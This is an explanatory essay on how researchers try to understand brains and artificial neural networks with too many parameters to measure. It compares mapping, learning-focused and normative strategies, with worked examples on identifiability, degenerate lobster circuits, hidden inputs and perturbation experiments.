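# Mapping, learning or optimality: three strategies for understanding brains and neural networks with too many parameters to measure

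## The question and the three strategies

Brains and artificial neural networks both have enormous numbers of adjustable parts, whose settings determine what the whole system does. Neuroscientists cannot measure most of these settings in a brain. Engineers can read every setting in an artificial network, but they often still cannot explain how the network works. Researchers have tried three broad strategies for understanding these systems: measure the parts and build an explanation from them, study how the system learns, or work out what a good solution to its task would look like.

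*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and that students on an ordinary machine-learning course come to understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of numbers. Anyone can print them out, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to explain from them how the network tells a cat from a dog. They conjectured that brains are similar, with rules of development and learning that are far easier to understand than what those rules produce. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) still describes understanding of the algorithm inside a trained network as rare, though it mentions exceptions, such as networks that do modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) using waves.

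### Neurons, networks and models

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals and passes them to other cells, mostly across junctions called synapses. A synapse may be strong or weak, and may make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses also change with experience, a property neuroscientists call plasticity. The strength of one synapse is a parameter, an adjustable quantity that determines how a system behaves.

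Researchers borrowed some of this vocabulary for artificial neural networks. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The weights are the network's parameters, and they correspond only roughly to synaptic strengths in a brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb dismisses the early McCulloch and Pitts account of neurons as "complete rubbish" because real nervous systems are wired quite differently.

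Engineers usually train a network by some version of gradient descent. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph, compares the output with the label and turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss L. For each weight w it then calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight takes a small step against its own slope:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

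Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many photographs, and the loss tends to fall. No one chooses the final weights, which is a large part of why people can't interpret them.

The word "model" needs more care, because people use it for very different things. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, define a model as a structure together with an interpretation of how the structure relates to the thing it represents. Their example is a single equation:

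τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest

This equation becomes a model of a resting neuron only once someone specifies that V stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane, V_rest for the voltage to which the cell returns when left alone, and τ for how slowly it returns. The model has two parameters, τ and V_rest, and each pair of values gives a different candidate neuron. The model space is the set of all candidates under consideration.

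A model of a brain works the same way, but with many more equations and parameters. The modeller decides how much detail to include. Levenstein and colleagues point out that one can model memory with realistic cells that have branches and ion channels (the pores that let charge through the membrane), or with a Hopfield network, whose units take only the values +1 and −1. A more detailed model has more features to check against experiment, but also more parameters to get wrong.

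### Running a model forward and working backward

Two neurons are enough to show why the parameters are hard to get. Suppose that neuron A sends a signal to neuron B, and that some other source, S, drives them both. Nobody is recording S. Let A fire at the same rate as S, and let B fire at the rate

B = wA + uS

where w is the strength of the synapse from A to B and u is the strength of the hidden input to B.

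If w is 0.5, u is 0.3 and S is 10 spikes per second, then A fires at 10 and B at 5 + 3 = 8. Calculating activity from known parameters in this way is forward simulation.

An experimenter normally faces the inverse problem of inferring the hidden parameters from the observed activity. Carboncopies' *Inverse Problem* treats the whole project of emulating a brain this way, as a search for a model whose predictions match the observations. In the example, the experimenter sees A at 10 and B at 8 one day, and A at 20 and B at 16 the next. B always fires at 0.8 times the rate of A, so w and u must add up to 0.8. The synapse could account for all of B's activity (w = 0.8, u = 0), or the hidden source could (w = 0, u = 0.8). More recordings couldn't separate w from u, because they would give the same ratio.

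A perturbation, a deliberate change to part of the system, helps determine w. If we force A up to 20 while S stays at 10, B goes to 13 when w is 0.5 and to 16 when w is 0.8, but stays at 8 when w is zero. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) build their research plan around this kind of experiment, stimulating neuron A and observing what happens to neuron B. In the abstract of the talk *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, Kording calls the usual alternative, estimating influences from observed activity, generally "ill-posed", meaning that the data do not determine a single answer.

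A wiring diagram would not solve the experimenter's problem either, because it would show that neuron A connects to neuron B but not how strongly. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who say that a diagram does not yield the dynamics of "even two neurons" without the strengths and timing of the connections.

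### The argument

The case for needing a strategy at all runs as follows.

1. The model space for a brain is enormous.
2. The data that neuroscientists usually have, which are recordings of activity and observations of behaviour, leave most of that space standing.
3. So fitting a model directly to those data will not pick out the right one.
4. So research needs a strategy that either narrows the space by some other means or changes the question.

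Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Boyden and Körding count hundreds of brain regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule. They conclude that this allows so many possible hypotheses that almost any one a researcher picks will be wrong.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim about particular kinds of data. Haspel and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to estimate the interactions between neurons from behaviour or ongoing activity, because many different neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour (degeneracy). *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes the same problem even in the retina, a comparatively accessible part of the nervous system, where large numbers of parameters leave too large a space of possible solutions. But premise 2 is qualified by the word "usually", and it may be false for the data an experimenter can collect by stimulating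 every neuron.

The step to 3 depends on what the model is for. A model can fit the data and predict new data of the same sort while being wrong about what produces them. In *The Roles of Machine Learning in Biomedical Science*, Kording, Benjamin and colleagues give the example of Lamarckian evolution, which accounts for much of what biologists observe about species but is wrong about how traits pass from parent to offspring. In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, the researcher Engel reports that the models that predicted best were sometimes the furthest from the system that generated the data. So direct fitting fails as a way of finding the mechanism, though it may work well for forecasting.

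The argument also leaves out the case Lillicrap and Kording began with, a trained network whose parameters are all known. There are no rival models to choose between, because the network itself is available, but nobody has a short description of how it works (Lillicrap and Kording discuss this as a question of compressibility). Having too many unknowns, having several models that fit the same data, and lacking a short description of a fully known system are different problems, so better microscopes might solve one without helping with another.

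### Three strategies

Reductionist mapping answers the question "What are the parts, and what does each do to the others?" Its supporters want to measure the components of a nervous system and their interactions, then use these measurements to simulate the whole, much as electrical engineers simulate a microprocessor from its transistors. Haspel and colleagues propose to do this for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, by finding the function that turns each neuron's inputs into its output. Supporters of mapping leave the inverse problem unchanged and try to narrow the set of possible models with better data, especially from perturbations.

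The learning-focused strategy changes the question to "How did the system come to be this way?" Researchers try to identify the architecture (the overall plan of connections), the objective, the learning rule that changes the parameters in response to experience, and the experience itself. The final parameters can stay unknown. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this strategy for brains because the genome limits how complex the innate part can be, whereas what an animal learns from the world has no such limit. Benjamin (2022) takes up the same programme in *Machine Learning As Tool And Theory For Computational Neuroscience*, a doctoral thesis that Kording supervised. The programme does not require brains to use gradient descent. In *Learning and its consequences*, one of the thesis's introductory chapters, Benjamin thinks it unlikely that they use it in any exact sense.

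In normative modelling, the modeller asks what a good solution to a problem would look like. The modeller writes down an objective function, a quantity that learning or evolution supposedly increases or decreases, adds the constraints under which the system has to work, derives the best solution and compares it with the real system. Levenstein and colleagues use the brain's control of body temperature as an example. One can explain the relevant neurons in the hypothalamus by the feedback loop they form, or by the need to hold body temperature steady under constraints of speed and reliability. The second explanation is the normative one. According to *The Computational Lens* (2023), postulating an objective narrows the search for theories. How useful this is depends on how good the underlying assumption is, and Levenstein and colleagues warn that evolution does not guarantee an optimal result.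 *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* adds that many successes so far concern simple, well-defined algorithms, such as keeping track of position by adding up velocity.

The vision scientist David Marr proposed levels of analysis, which Rutt lists in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience* as behavioural goal, algorithm and neural implementation. Normative modelling fits the level of the goal, and reductionist mapping fits the level of implementation. Learning has no level of its own, because a learning process itself has a goal, an algorithm and an implementation.

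The strategies overlap. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) deals with theories that derive learning rules from an objective function, which belong to both the learning-focused and normative strategies. Benjamin also describes the aim of a learning framework as a "normative understanding". But the two strategies can give different explanations of the same pattern. Suppose an adult animal's visual system encodes common features of the world more precisely than rare ones. A normative modeller would show that this makes the best use of limited capacity. Benjamin and collaborators instead trained artificial networks by gradient descent and found that efficient codes of this kind emerged from the training, which makes the pattern a by-product of how the system learned.

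### Where the division comes from

None of these works sets out mapping, learning and optimality as three answers to one problem. The three strategies are a way of grouping existing research programmes, and other people have grouped them differently.

Levenstein and colleagues divide explanations into descriptive, mechanistic and normative, which answer "what", "how" and "why" questions respectively. Place cells, for example, are neurons in the hippocampus whose activity depends on where an animal is. A descriptive model relates their firing to the animal's position, a mechanistic one derives the firing from the cells' inputs and connections, and a normative one starts from the animal's need to know where it is. Levenstein and colleagues treat learning as one of several processes, along with evolution, that might do the optimising, rather than as a separate category of explanation.

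Kording, Benjamin and colleagues come closer when they list objectives, algorithms and mechanisms as things a modeller may want to understand, with the brain's learning algorithms as their example of algorithms. Benjamin's thesis contains the remaining contrasts in separate places. One is between studying how computations arise and describing the computations themselves, and the other is between explanation by learning and explanation by optimality. An older scheme, recalled by Haspel and colleagues, fits about as well as any of these. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished between explaining an animal by its mechanisms, its individual development, the function of its traits and its evolutionary history. If evolutionary history is left out and learning is counted as part of development, roughly the three strategies remain.

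Konrad Kording co-wrote the 2019 case for studying learning and then the 2023 and 2025 cases for mapping the worm, so the three strategies don't belong to three rival camps.

### What a model is for

Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, argued that many disagreements about a model's merit come from differences in what people want from it, rather than from how it is built or validated. They used an informal internet survey to confirm that goals in the field vary, and asked modellers to state theirs. Prediction, repair and explanation are the goals that matter most for comparing the three strategies.

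A researcher who only wants to make predictions may not need any of the three strategies. Someone decoding a paralysed patient's brain activity to move a robotic arm cares about accuracy, and general-purpose machine learning tends to do very well at this. When Kording, Benjamin and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons from outside variables, neural networks and a method based on decision trees considerably outperformed a standard statistical model. The researchers admit that these methods are hard to interpret. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta goes further in Brain Inspired's *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), suggesting that the best predictive models may provide less understanding.

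Repairing a system requires knowing what an intervention would do, and reductionist mapping, if it works, has the most to offer for this purpose. Boyden and Körding imagine screening drugs on a simulated worm. A normative model would presumably be less useful to a doctor, because it describes what a healthy system should achieve but doesn't locate the broken part. The learning-focused strategy falls somewhere between the two. Lillicrap and Kording argue that an artificial network's training recipe is far more useful than its finished weights to anyone who wants to alter the system. However, the recipe alone is not enough to predict what a particular unit does.

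The strategies differ most over explanation, because researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. Haspel and colleagues observe that for some researchers, understanding a brain means being able to simulate it, while for others it means knowing what its activity represents. Even Haspel and colleagues regard a validated simulation of the worm as a first step, since its dynamics would still have to be interpreted in terms such as memory and decisions. *The Computational Lens* says the normative approach gives more succinct and unifying accounts of what a piece of the brain is for, but ties them less closely to biophysical evidence. Lillicrap and Kording would settle for an account of how the brain learns to work, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to communicate a working model of the rest.

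## Can measurement single out one model of a brain?

According to *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020), each cubic millimetre of cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, holds roughly 50,000 neurons, and each neuron may support about 6,000 adjustable synapses. That makes 300 million synapses per cubic millimetre, and the paper puts the total for the entire brain at over 100 trillion. Even if each synapse could only be strong or weak, one cubic millimetre would have 2^300,000,000 possible settings, a number with about 90 million digits.

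Boyden and Körding's claim that almost any hypothesis in such a large space is wrong applies to synapses as well as to cell types and molecules. If exactly one of N candidates is right, the fraction that is wrong is (N − 1)/N, which approaches one as N grows. The claim is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the right candidate is hard to find. That depends on how many candidates each experiment eliminates. Testing a million candidates one at a time takes about half a million tests on average, whereas twenty tests are enough if each eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

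Boyden and Körding object mainly to testing hypotheses one at a time, which they write rarely leads to an understanding of the mechanism. They want to measure whole nervous systems instead. So the large number of possible models is a reason not to guess and check, but it doesn't show that measurement can't find the right model.

Lillicrap and Kording make a stronger claim, using the board game Go. They estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games (800 moves with 100 possibilities each), and they call knowledge that halves the number of allowable games "essentially useless". One halving is useless, but about 5,300 would leave a single game, since 2^5,315 is roughly 10^1600, and a large laboratory could conceivably run that many experiments. Their pessimism is justified for the number of all possible games, which they put at more than 10^(10^48), because narrowing those to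 one would take about 3 × 10^48 halvings.

The number of halvings needed is the logarithm of the number of candidates, and for a brain it grows only in proportion to the number of synapses. Doubling the synapses squares the number of candidates but only doubles the number of halvings. The questions must be well chosen, because a question eliminates no candidates if an earlier answer already implies its answer.

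### A budget in bits

Each halving supplies one bit of information, so we can estimate how many bits it would take to pin down the synapses of a human brain and how long a recording would need to run. Suppose that every synapse has one of 26 distinguishable strengths. Singling out one of 26 takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Suppose also that an experimenter records 1,000 neurons, and that each of them supplies one independent bit per millisecond by firing or staying silent. Then:

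bits needed = 10^14 × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10^14

bits per second = 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6

time = 4.7 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 15 years

Fifteen years is no longer than many scientific projects take. But the assumption about what the neurons supply is far too generous.

To supply a full bit every millisecond, a neuron would have to fire in half of all milliseconds, at random, which means 500 spikes per second. Suppose it fires five times per second instead. The chance p of a spike in any millisecond is then 0.005, and the information per millisecond is at most

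−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.045 bits.

This increases the 15 years to about 330. Neurons are not independent of each other either, so the thousandth adds much less than the first.

A more basic error is to count bits of activity as bits about synapses. If θ stands for the parameters and D for the recorded data, what the data reveal about the parameters is

I(θ; D) = H(D) − H(D | θ)

where H(D) measures how varied the recordings are and H(D | θ) measures how varied they would still be for someone who already knew every parameter. The second quantity covers noise and the unpredictability of whatever the animal happens to see. The budget counted only H(D). In the earlier example of neurons A and B with their hidden source S, endless recording fixed the sum of w and u at 0.8 and supplied nothing at all about how to divide it between them.

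Most synapses would also be on neurons that were not recorded. A thousand neurons receive about 6 million synapses, or one in 17 million of the total. To reach the others, the experimenter would have to keep moving the electrodes, and by the end many of the synapses measured first would have changed because the subject would have kept learning.

The budget is too strict in treating every synapse as a separate unknown. If a neuron's type and position help to predict its synapses, researchers need fewer bits, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

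Recording is also improving. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, cite a doubling time of about 7.4 years for the number of neurons that researchers can record simultaneously with single-spike resolution. At that rate, they calculated, it would take more than a century to reach the million to billion neurons in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, still give a doubling time of about seven years for electrical recordings. They expect heat, light damage and light scattering in tissue to keep limiting recordings from living brains.

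Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) that recordings capture at most tens of thousands of neurons at once, a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. Some of these recordings use calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow but can smooth away fast changes in firing.

If the number of recorded neurons began at 1,000 and doubled every 7.4 years, collecting enough bits would take about 37 years instead of 330. So the number of synapses would not by itself make measurement impossible, provided that the data were informative and independent.

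Simulations provide some direct evidence for this. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons from simulated spiking* (2015) presents a method for inferring the connections among 1,000 simulated neurons from their spikes. With a million possible synapses, there were 2^1,000,000 possible wiring patterns. One of the networks contained a synfire chain, a series of groups of neurons in which each group activates the next. The chain never became active during the recording, but the method recovered it, and activity travelled down the chain when the researchers stimulated the inferred model.

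The method was given every spike of every neuron, and the parameters stayed constant throughout. Qian and colleagues think that inferring exact synaptic weights from activity would be extremely hard even if someone recorded every relevant neuron. But in their mathematical analysis, their estimate converges on the true weights for a linear network driven by random noise, if every neuron is recorded for an unlimited time.

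### The same rhythm from different circuits

Premise 2 of the argument is that the usual data leave most of the model space standing. It concerns identifiability. A model is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of those data would single out one parameter setting, or in symbols, if

P(D | θ₁) = P(D | θ₂) only when θ₁ = θ₂.

Identifiability depends on the kind of data as well as the model. A circuit that can't be identified from its behaviour alone may be identifiable from experiments that stimulate its neurons.

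The standard example of degeneracy comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons in a lobster's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, with seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, giving 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They simulated every pairing of the two sets, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

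About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. They still included all 150 combinations of neurons. Two circuits could have nearly identical rhythms even though the conductances that Prinz and colleagues compared all differed by at least a factor of three.

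Singling out one of 20,250,000 circuits takes 24.3 bits, and matching the real rhythm supplied 5.5 of them. Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter test, selecting circuits that came within 10 per cent of one particular rhythm on every feature. For a rhythm of medium speed, 633 circuits passed. This test supplied about 15 bits in total, but most of the synapses still ranged from absent to very strong across those 633 circuits.

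The rhythm did constrain some parts of the circuit. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits that passed the 15-feature test, although the simulations allowed values up to 100. The same synapse is weak in the real animal. The choice of pacemaker largely determined the speed of the rhythm. An experimenter who measured only the rhythm could therefore learn something about this synapse and the pacemaker, but very little about the strengths of the other six synapses.

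How far this applies to living animals is disputed. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that the parameters of real circuits vary widely. Prinz and colleagues could cite measurements of ion channels in the same identified neuron that differed several-fold between animals. But they called their models only "semi-realistic" and acknowledged that they might have found fewer successful circuits if they had required each one to work under the chemical signals that alter the rhythm in living animals. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected real stomatogastric neurons of four types to the same simulated neuron, so that they could set the synapses themselves.

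Premise 2 needs only the weaker claim that different circuits could produce the same rhythm, because then no one could infer the circuit from the rhythm. The stronger claim, that real lobsters do differ this much, matters because researchers could otherwise measure the synapses in one lobster and use them as a guide to the next.

Degeneracy isn't equally severe for all parameters. A later simulation study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 different parameter sets with similar rhythms and altered each one. The rhythms tolerated changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels, so they presumably also carry less information about the synapses than about the channels. Artificial networks trained on the same task can also differ from each other, and *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across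 Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that penalties favouring sparse or simple weights made the solutions more alike.

### Neurons that nobody records

The lobster circuits were ambiguous even though the simulation included every neuron. Most recordings also leave out nearly all the neurons that drive the recorded ones, and an unrecorded input shared by two neurons can look just like a synapse between them.

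In the earlier example, A always fired at exactly the same rate as the hidden source S. Now let A fluctuate for reasons of its own as well, which is more realistic and ought to make things easier. An experimenter who estimates the influence of A on B from their joint activity, by fitting a straight line, gets the slope

w + u × Cov(S, A) / Var(A)

where w and u are again the true strengths of the synapse and the hidden input, Cov(S, A) measures how closely S and A vary together and Var(A) measures how much A varies. Suppose that there is no synapse at all, so w = 0, and that u = 0.8. If S contributes 4 units of variance to A and A's private fluctuations contribute 1, the slope is 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. The experimenter would report a fairly strong synapse where none exists.

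More data make this worse, in a sense. A hundred times as much recording would shrink the margin of error tenfold but leave the estimate near 0.64. Timing helps only to a limited extent, because a signal from S that reached A a few milliseconds before B would also look like a synaptic delay.

The same problem can mislead researchers about a circuit's general mechanism. Qian and colleagues simulated two circuits that both add up an input over time and remember the total. In a line attractor, the remembered activity keeps re-exciting itself. In a feedforward chain, each stage passes activity to the next and no stage sustains itself. They recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five internal variables to each recording. Both fits were excellent, but both fitted models were line attractors.

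The reason lies in how a small model can produce a long memory. A single unit's response to input decays over some time τ, say 10 milliseconds. A pattern of activity that feeds back on itself with strength λ lasts for τ/(1 − λ), which is one second when λ is 0.99. A chain has no such feedback and can hold a memory for only about τ times the number of stages, so five stages would give 50 milliseconds and one second would take a hundred stages. A five-variable model can therefore match a one-second memory only by feeding activity back on itself, whatever the real circuit does. When the true circuit had symmetric connections, the fitted model did not contain a spurious attractor. But an experimenter would already have to know about the connections to tell whether to trust the fit.

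Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tried something similar with a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. They knew every connection in its 36-unit circuit. They first used this true circuit to forecast the activity, but set the input from the eyes to zero. The forecast was worse than predicting a constant average of past activity, because activity in the circuit dies away without visual input. Anyone who ranked models by forecasting error without the sensory input would therefore have rejected the correct model.

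Lueckmann and colleagues then supplied the missing input and used a large language model to write and revise candidate models as computer code, keeping those that predicted best. The best model beat the standard forecasting methods on new stretches of activity under familiar stimuli. However, it failed on a combination of stripe movements absent from its training, and its connections did not match the real ones. Adding the input was therefore necessary here but not enough.

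Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel, whose work Nautilus describes, have a partial remedy for models that predict well for the wrong reasons. They fit models to separate samples of the data and keep only the features that the models share, since real features should recur across samples and noise should not. On synthetic data, this found the correct model. However, it would not help with an unrecorded common input, because the false synapse of 0.64 would appear in every sample.

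### What stimulation can settle

If the experimenter uses light or an electrode to set A's firing on a random schedule, A's firing no longer depends on S. Cov(S, A) falls to zero and the slope becomes w, the quantity the experimenter wanted. Randomised drug trials work for the same reason. The method works however many hidden influences there are on B, known or unknown, as long as they don't affect the schedule.

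Stimulation still leaves one ambiguity because it reveals the total effect of A on B, including any effect that travels through other neurons. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) describes a four-neuron circuit in which neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly but also excites neuron 3, which inhibits neuron 2. Leaving out the fourth neuron, if the synapse from 1 to 2 has strength 0.5, the one from 1 to 3 has strength 0.6 and the one from 3 to 2 has strength −0.5, then the total effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.2, the same as a single synapse of strength 0.2. The paper also finds that a neuron's own properties, such as the short pause it needs after each spike, can mimic input from hidden neurons, and that possibly infinitely many circuits would produce the same apparent connection.

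An experimenter who can record and stimulate every neuron can remove this ambiguity, at least in a simple case. Let x be the list of all neurons' activities, W the table of direct connections and s the stimulation. In a linear network that has settled down,

x = Wx + s, and therefore x = (I − W)⁻¹ s

where I is the identity matrix. Stimulating each neuron in turn and recording all the others fills in the table T = (I − W)⁻¹, column by column. The direct connections are then W = I − T⁻¹. For the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, 302 stimulations would provide 302 × 302 = 91,204 measurements for the same number of unknowns.

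Real neurons are not linear, and small errors in T can become large errors in W. But the example still disproves any version of premise 2 that covers all possible data. The premise is true when neuroscientists observe behaviour or passively record a small part of a large circuit, which is what they mostly do. The later section on mapping discusses whether the tools exist to do better.

### When activity is simpler than the circuit

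Gao and Ganguli give a reason to worry less about unrecorded neurons. When neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons during a tightly controlled task and average over many repetitions, the activity usually varies along far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Each dimension is a pattern of activity across the whole group, and adding a few of these patterns in changing proportions reproduces most of the neurons' activity. Plotting these patterns over time has often helped researchers understand what a circuit is computing.

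Gao and Ganguli explain this with a quantity called neuronal task complexity, which is roughly the number of different activity patterns that could appear during an experiment. It depends on the range of things the animal does and how smoothly its neurons' activity changes from one to the next. A monkey that only reaches in eight directions can't show very many patterns. Gao and Ganguli proved that the task complexity sets an upper limit on the number of dimensions. They also proved that the number of neurons one has to record grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity and doesn't depend on the total number of neurons in the circuit. If the complexity went from 100 to 10,000, the number of neurons required would double.

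For single trials, without averaging, they found that accurate decoding roughly requires

M > K, P > K and SNR × √(MP) > K

where M is the number of recorded neurons, P the number of stimuli or behavioural states, K the number of dimensions and SNR the ratio of signal to noise. With 20 dimensions and a poor ratio of 0.1, the product MP has to exceed 40,000. A little over 200 neurons and 200 stimuli would do, and so would 400 neurons and just over 100 stimuli.

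The theory assumes that the task is simple and that the patterns are oriented more or less at random relative to individual neurons, so that every neuron carries a little of every pattern and any sample will do. If a few specialised neurons carried something important, a small sample would probably miss them. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), however, concludes that accurate reconstruction requires large recordings, because a reconstruction from extremely few neurons can differ greatly from the true low-dimensional dynamics even when one knows the underlying equations.

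The bigger limitation is that describing the activity does not give us a model of the circuit, and simple activity makes the circuit harder to identify. Suppose that each neuron's next activity is a weighted sum of all the neurons' current activity, x(t + 1) = Wx(t), where W is the table of weights, and that the activity stays within K dimensions. We can add to W any table Z that gives zero for every pattern that occurred, and W + Z will predict the recordings exactly as well as W. With N neurons, the recordings determine only N × K of the N² numbers needed to specify W. For 1,000 neurons and ten dimensions, that is 10,000 out of a million, or 1 per cent.

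Gao and Ganguli conclude that recording more neurons during the same simple task will not produce richer data, and that experimenters should therefore make the tasks more complex. This would raise K, but it would also give up some of the simplicity that made small samples sufficient.

### Settling for a class of models

Perhaps nobody needs to find the one true setting of the parameters. Kording and colleagues, who want to predict the physiology of synapses from detailed images of tissue, say that the parameters they infer would define an equivalence class. Each parameter would summarise the net effect of many microscopic details, and they would judge it by whether it predicts correctly, not whether it corresponds to a particular molecule.

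Kulkarni and Bassett (2024), in *Towards principles of brain network organization and function*, note that in fields from physics to biology, the behavior of many models with large numbers of parameters depends mostly on a few combinations of those parameters. A theory of sound, for example, requires the density and compressibility of the air but not the shape of each molecule. In the example of A and B, the combination is w + u, so someone who only wants to predict B from A can use any values of w and u that add up to 0.8.

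However, models are equivalent only with respect to some set of tests. If someone stimulates A, the pairs that add up to 0.8 lead to different predictions. A single synapse of 0.2 summarizes the four-neuron circuit well until a drug silences neuron 3, which raises the effect of neuron 1 to 0.5. So a researcher who is content with a class of models has to decide in advance which interventions the class should cover. Kording and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want to test their predictions on drugs and other perturbations that weren't used to fit the model.

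Gao and Ganguli suggest studying the whole class of models that fit the data. If every model in the class shares some feature, researchers can be confident of that feature without knowing which model is right. The weak LP-to-PY synapse in the lobster circuits is nearly such a feature. Gao and Ganguli's example is the network that controls cell division in yeast. Other researchers had counted the possible networks that would produce the same cycle and found an astronomical number, of which only 3 per cent were more robust than the one yeast has. This suggests that evolution favoured robustness, which no one could have learned by examining the yeast network alone. The approach requires a way to count or sample the whole class, however. Prinz and colleagues could simulate every circuit on their grid because each had only three neurons.

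### Adding a wiring diagram

A connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses, narrows the set of possible models without any recording of neural activity. Most pairs of neurons in a brain have no synapse between them, so the map shows that most of the possible connections have zero strength. If the size or number of the synapses also indicates their relative strengths, only a few unknowns per neuron may remain. With two unknowns per neuron, a model of 1,000 neurons would have 2,000 unknowns instead of a million.

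This worked well in the simulated zebrafish. Lueckmann and colleagues repeated their search with a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The connections in the resulting model had the right signs and closely matching strengths, and the model also worked for the unfamiliar stripe movements. However, the list was complete and correct, and the model received the fish's visual input and had data from all 36 units.

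Maps of real brains provide less information. In *Constraining computational models using electron microscopy wiring diagrams*, Litwin-Kumar and Turaga (2019) warn that even a complete connectome leaves many relevant parameters unknown, and that a partial one brings back the problem of hidden neurons. Kording and colleagues add that synapses that look alike can behave differently.

Recording a few neurons may make up for some of this. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises theoretical work showing that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different dynamics, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can be enough to choose between them. The diagram shows which neurons can influence one another, and the activity of the recorded neurons then constrains what the rest can be doing.

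This restores the ability to predict activity, which is less than knowing every parameter. It also requires an accurate map and a roughly correct equation for each neuron. If real neurons do something the equation doesn't allow for, fitting will adjust the unknown parameters to compensate. The model may then predict familiar activity well but wrongly predict what happens when someone perturbs the brain.

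### Proofs of identifiability

The most precise answer to premise 2 comes from a mathematical treatment of perturbation experiments. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, study models in which a few hidden variables x change over time and produce the recorded activity y. Leaving out the measurement noise, the model is

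x(t + 1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

y(t) = f(x(t))

Here g is the rule by which the hidden variables evolve, f turns them into recordings, u is the stimulation and B determines which variables the stimulation reaches. The list m contains a 0 for each variable the experimenter is currently controlling and a 1 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. While the experimenter controls a variable, neither its own past nor the other variables influence it.

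Without stimulation, this model is not identifiable. For any invertible matrix M, the new variables z = Mx are mixtures of the old ones, and rewriting f and g to suit z gives exactly the same predicted recordings. Tolle and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, such mixtures (together with a shift of the zero point) are the only ambiguity left. Interventions remove the mixing because controlling one true variable cuts it off from its past and leaves the others alone, and a model whose variables are mixtures can't reproduce this.

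The proof requires that for every pair of variables, some experiment controls exactly one of the two. The variables can then be identified, except for their order, scale and zero point, which are matters of labelling. Meeting this requirement for 25 variables takes only five patterns of stimulation if each variable has its own five-digit binary code and each experiment controls the variables with a 1 in a given position. The 2026 version of the theory extends the 2025 version from linear to nonlinear dynamics, including circuits that can settle into either of two states.

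In simulations of such a two-state circuit, Tolle and colleagues increased the number of interventions from none to about 600, and the accuracy of the recovered variables rose from near chance to near perfect. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. The usual measure of fit, how well the model reconstructs the recordings, stayed close to its maximum throughout, even when the recovered variables were wrong. Giving the model only the starting state and testing how well it predicted everything that followed was a better guide to whether the variables were right.

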